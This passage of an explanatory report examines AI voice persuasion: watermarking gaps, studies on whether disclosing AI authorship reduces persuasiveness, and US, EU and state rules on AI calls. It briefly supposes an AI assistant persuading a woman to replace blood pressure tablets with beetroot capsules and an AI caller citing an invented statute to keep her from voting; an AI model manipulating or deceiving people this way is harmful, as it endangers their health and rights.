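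To do better, detectors would need to cover most of the voices in circulation. OpenAI hopes to support checks that work across companies, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose not to watermark its output. Partial coverage might make matters worse. In text experiments, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (*The Implied Truth Effect*, 2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. Listeners who get used to labels on artificial audio could likewise become more likely to believe an unlabeled clone.

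### Does disclosure weaken persuasion?

In text, disclosing that an AI wrote an argument seems to make little difference to how persuasive people find it. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels had no significant effect, even though nearly everyone believed the labels. With roughly 530 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a reduction of a point or two, but probably not one large enough to make the messages harmless.

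Disclosure also seems to make little difference to how persuasive an AI is in conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI, and some were told it was a human expert. The AI reduced belief by about as much whether it was described as an AI or as a human. People in several of the larger experiments also changed their minds despite knowing they might be talking to an AI.

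The best evidence from voice comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a voice chatbot or from human workers. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it didn't reveal what it was, but its sales fell by about 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. Customers who knew were curt and considered the caller less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

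The most likely explanation is that nobody paid the customers to listen. People in a survey have agreed to read or hear the argument, and once they do, its source matters little. A customer who has just picked up the phone can use the disclosure to decide whether to listen at all. If so, disclosure protects people mainly by leading them not to listen. The results could also reflect differences between speech and text, or between buying something and agreeing with a policy.

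In the worked example, a campaign with a 2% completion rate cost $13.80 per person persuaded. If disclosure cut the completion rate by 80%, to 0.4%, the cost would rise to $53.80, even if the caller remained just as persuasive to those who stayed on the line. The increase today is probably smaller, because Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly to disclosure, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019. Disclosure later in the call also reduced sales less, so a rule that lets the caller choose when to disclose would protect people less.

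Warnings on fabricated video are only partly effective. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky had people watch a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even after being warned that the video was fake. Unlike that warning, a general notice that a caller is an AI doesn't tell people which claims to discount.

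### United States federal law

On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A caller generally needs the recipient's prior consent to call a mobile phone with such a voice, whether or not the voice imitates anyone. Political and other noncommercial callers may call a home landline up to three times in 30 days without consent. Callers must also identify who is responsible for the call.

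People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple the amount if the violation was deliberate. The campaign in the worked example spent $1,380 to complete 2,000 calls, and it could owe $1 million if they all went to mobile phones without consent. This liability probably deters organizations within reach of an American court from mass AI calling more than all the technical safeguards together.

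Campaigns can get consent fairly easily, though. Voters often give them their phone numbers, which can be enough for a political call. Those voters are mostly supporters, the people an AI most readily got to act in the text experiments. The ruling doesn't require the AI to disclose that it is an AI, and it doesn't apply when a voter starts the conversation herself in an app. It also carries less weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law.

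Older rules against deception still apply to calls that use AI. The FCC fined Kramer for falsifying caller ID, which was illegal long before voice cloning existed.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules on manipulation, emotion recognition and disclosure, and they took effect on different dates. An amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed some of them.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception | February 2, 2025 |
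| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Duty to label deepfakes and to tell people when a system is recognizing their emotions | August 2, 2026 |
| Duty to put machine-readable marks in generated audio, images, video and text | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
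| Stricter requirements for emotion recognition in other settings | December 2, 2027 |

The ban on manipulation applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The cooking assistant that persuades a woman to replace her blood pressure tablets with beetroot capsules would probably meet all the conditions. The call that uses an invented statute to keep her from voting is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether losing a vote is significant harm. An accurate but relentless argument for a tax cut would almost certainly be legal.

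Emotion recognition is one area where the law treats speech and text differently. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes a person's voice and face but not the words they type. A campaign that used AI to detect doubt in voters' voices would therefore have to tell them it was doing so, but not if it used AI to detect doubt in their typed messages.

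People must be told they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction with it, unless this is already obvious. That timing fits the evidence from the sales calls, where early disclosure had the largest effect. The exception made sense for older, robotic voices, but it should rarely apply to modern AI callers.

The duty to mark generated content seems to be changing what companies do. OpenAI extended its watermarks to text in the EU on October 5 and says it did so because of the Act. It announced the audio watermark two days before the first deadline.

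### State laws

California has gone further than most American states. A law in force since 2019 bans using a bot online to influence a vote or a purchase while misleading people about whether it is human. It covers websites and apps but not ordinary phone calls. Since January 2025, California has also required a live human to introduce certain automated calls and say whether the recorded message uses an AI-generated voice. That law applies to prerecorded messages, so it may not cover an AI caller that generates its replies during the call.

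California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's disclosure rules. It requires companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detection tool. Small developers are exempt, including most people who adapt an open-weight model.

Other states focus on narrower problems. Utah requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if the customers clearly ask. Tennessee protects people's voices against unauthorized imitation. New Hampshire, where voters received Kramer's calls, passed a law in 2024 that requires deceptive deepfakes of candidates and officials to carry a disclosure shortly before an election.

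Laws against political deepfakes are vulnerable in court because American law strongly protects political speech, including much that is false. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two such laws in California, one of them on free-speech grounds. Rules about consent and disclosure are easier to defend because they restrict how a persuader makes contact rather than what it argues. For the same reason, they do little to protect a voter who knowingly chooses to ask an AI about the election and gets a slanted answer.
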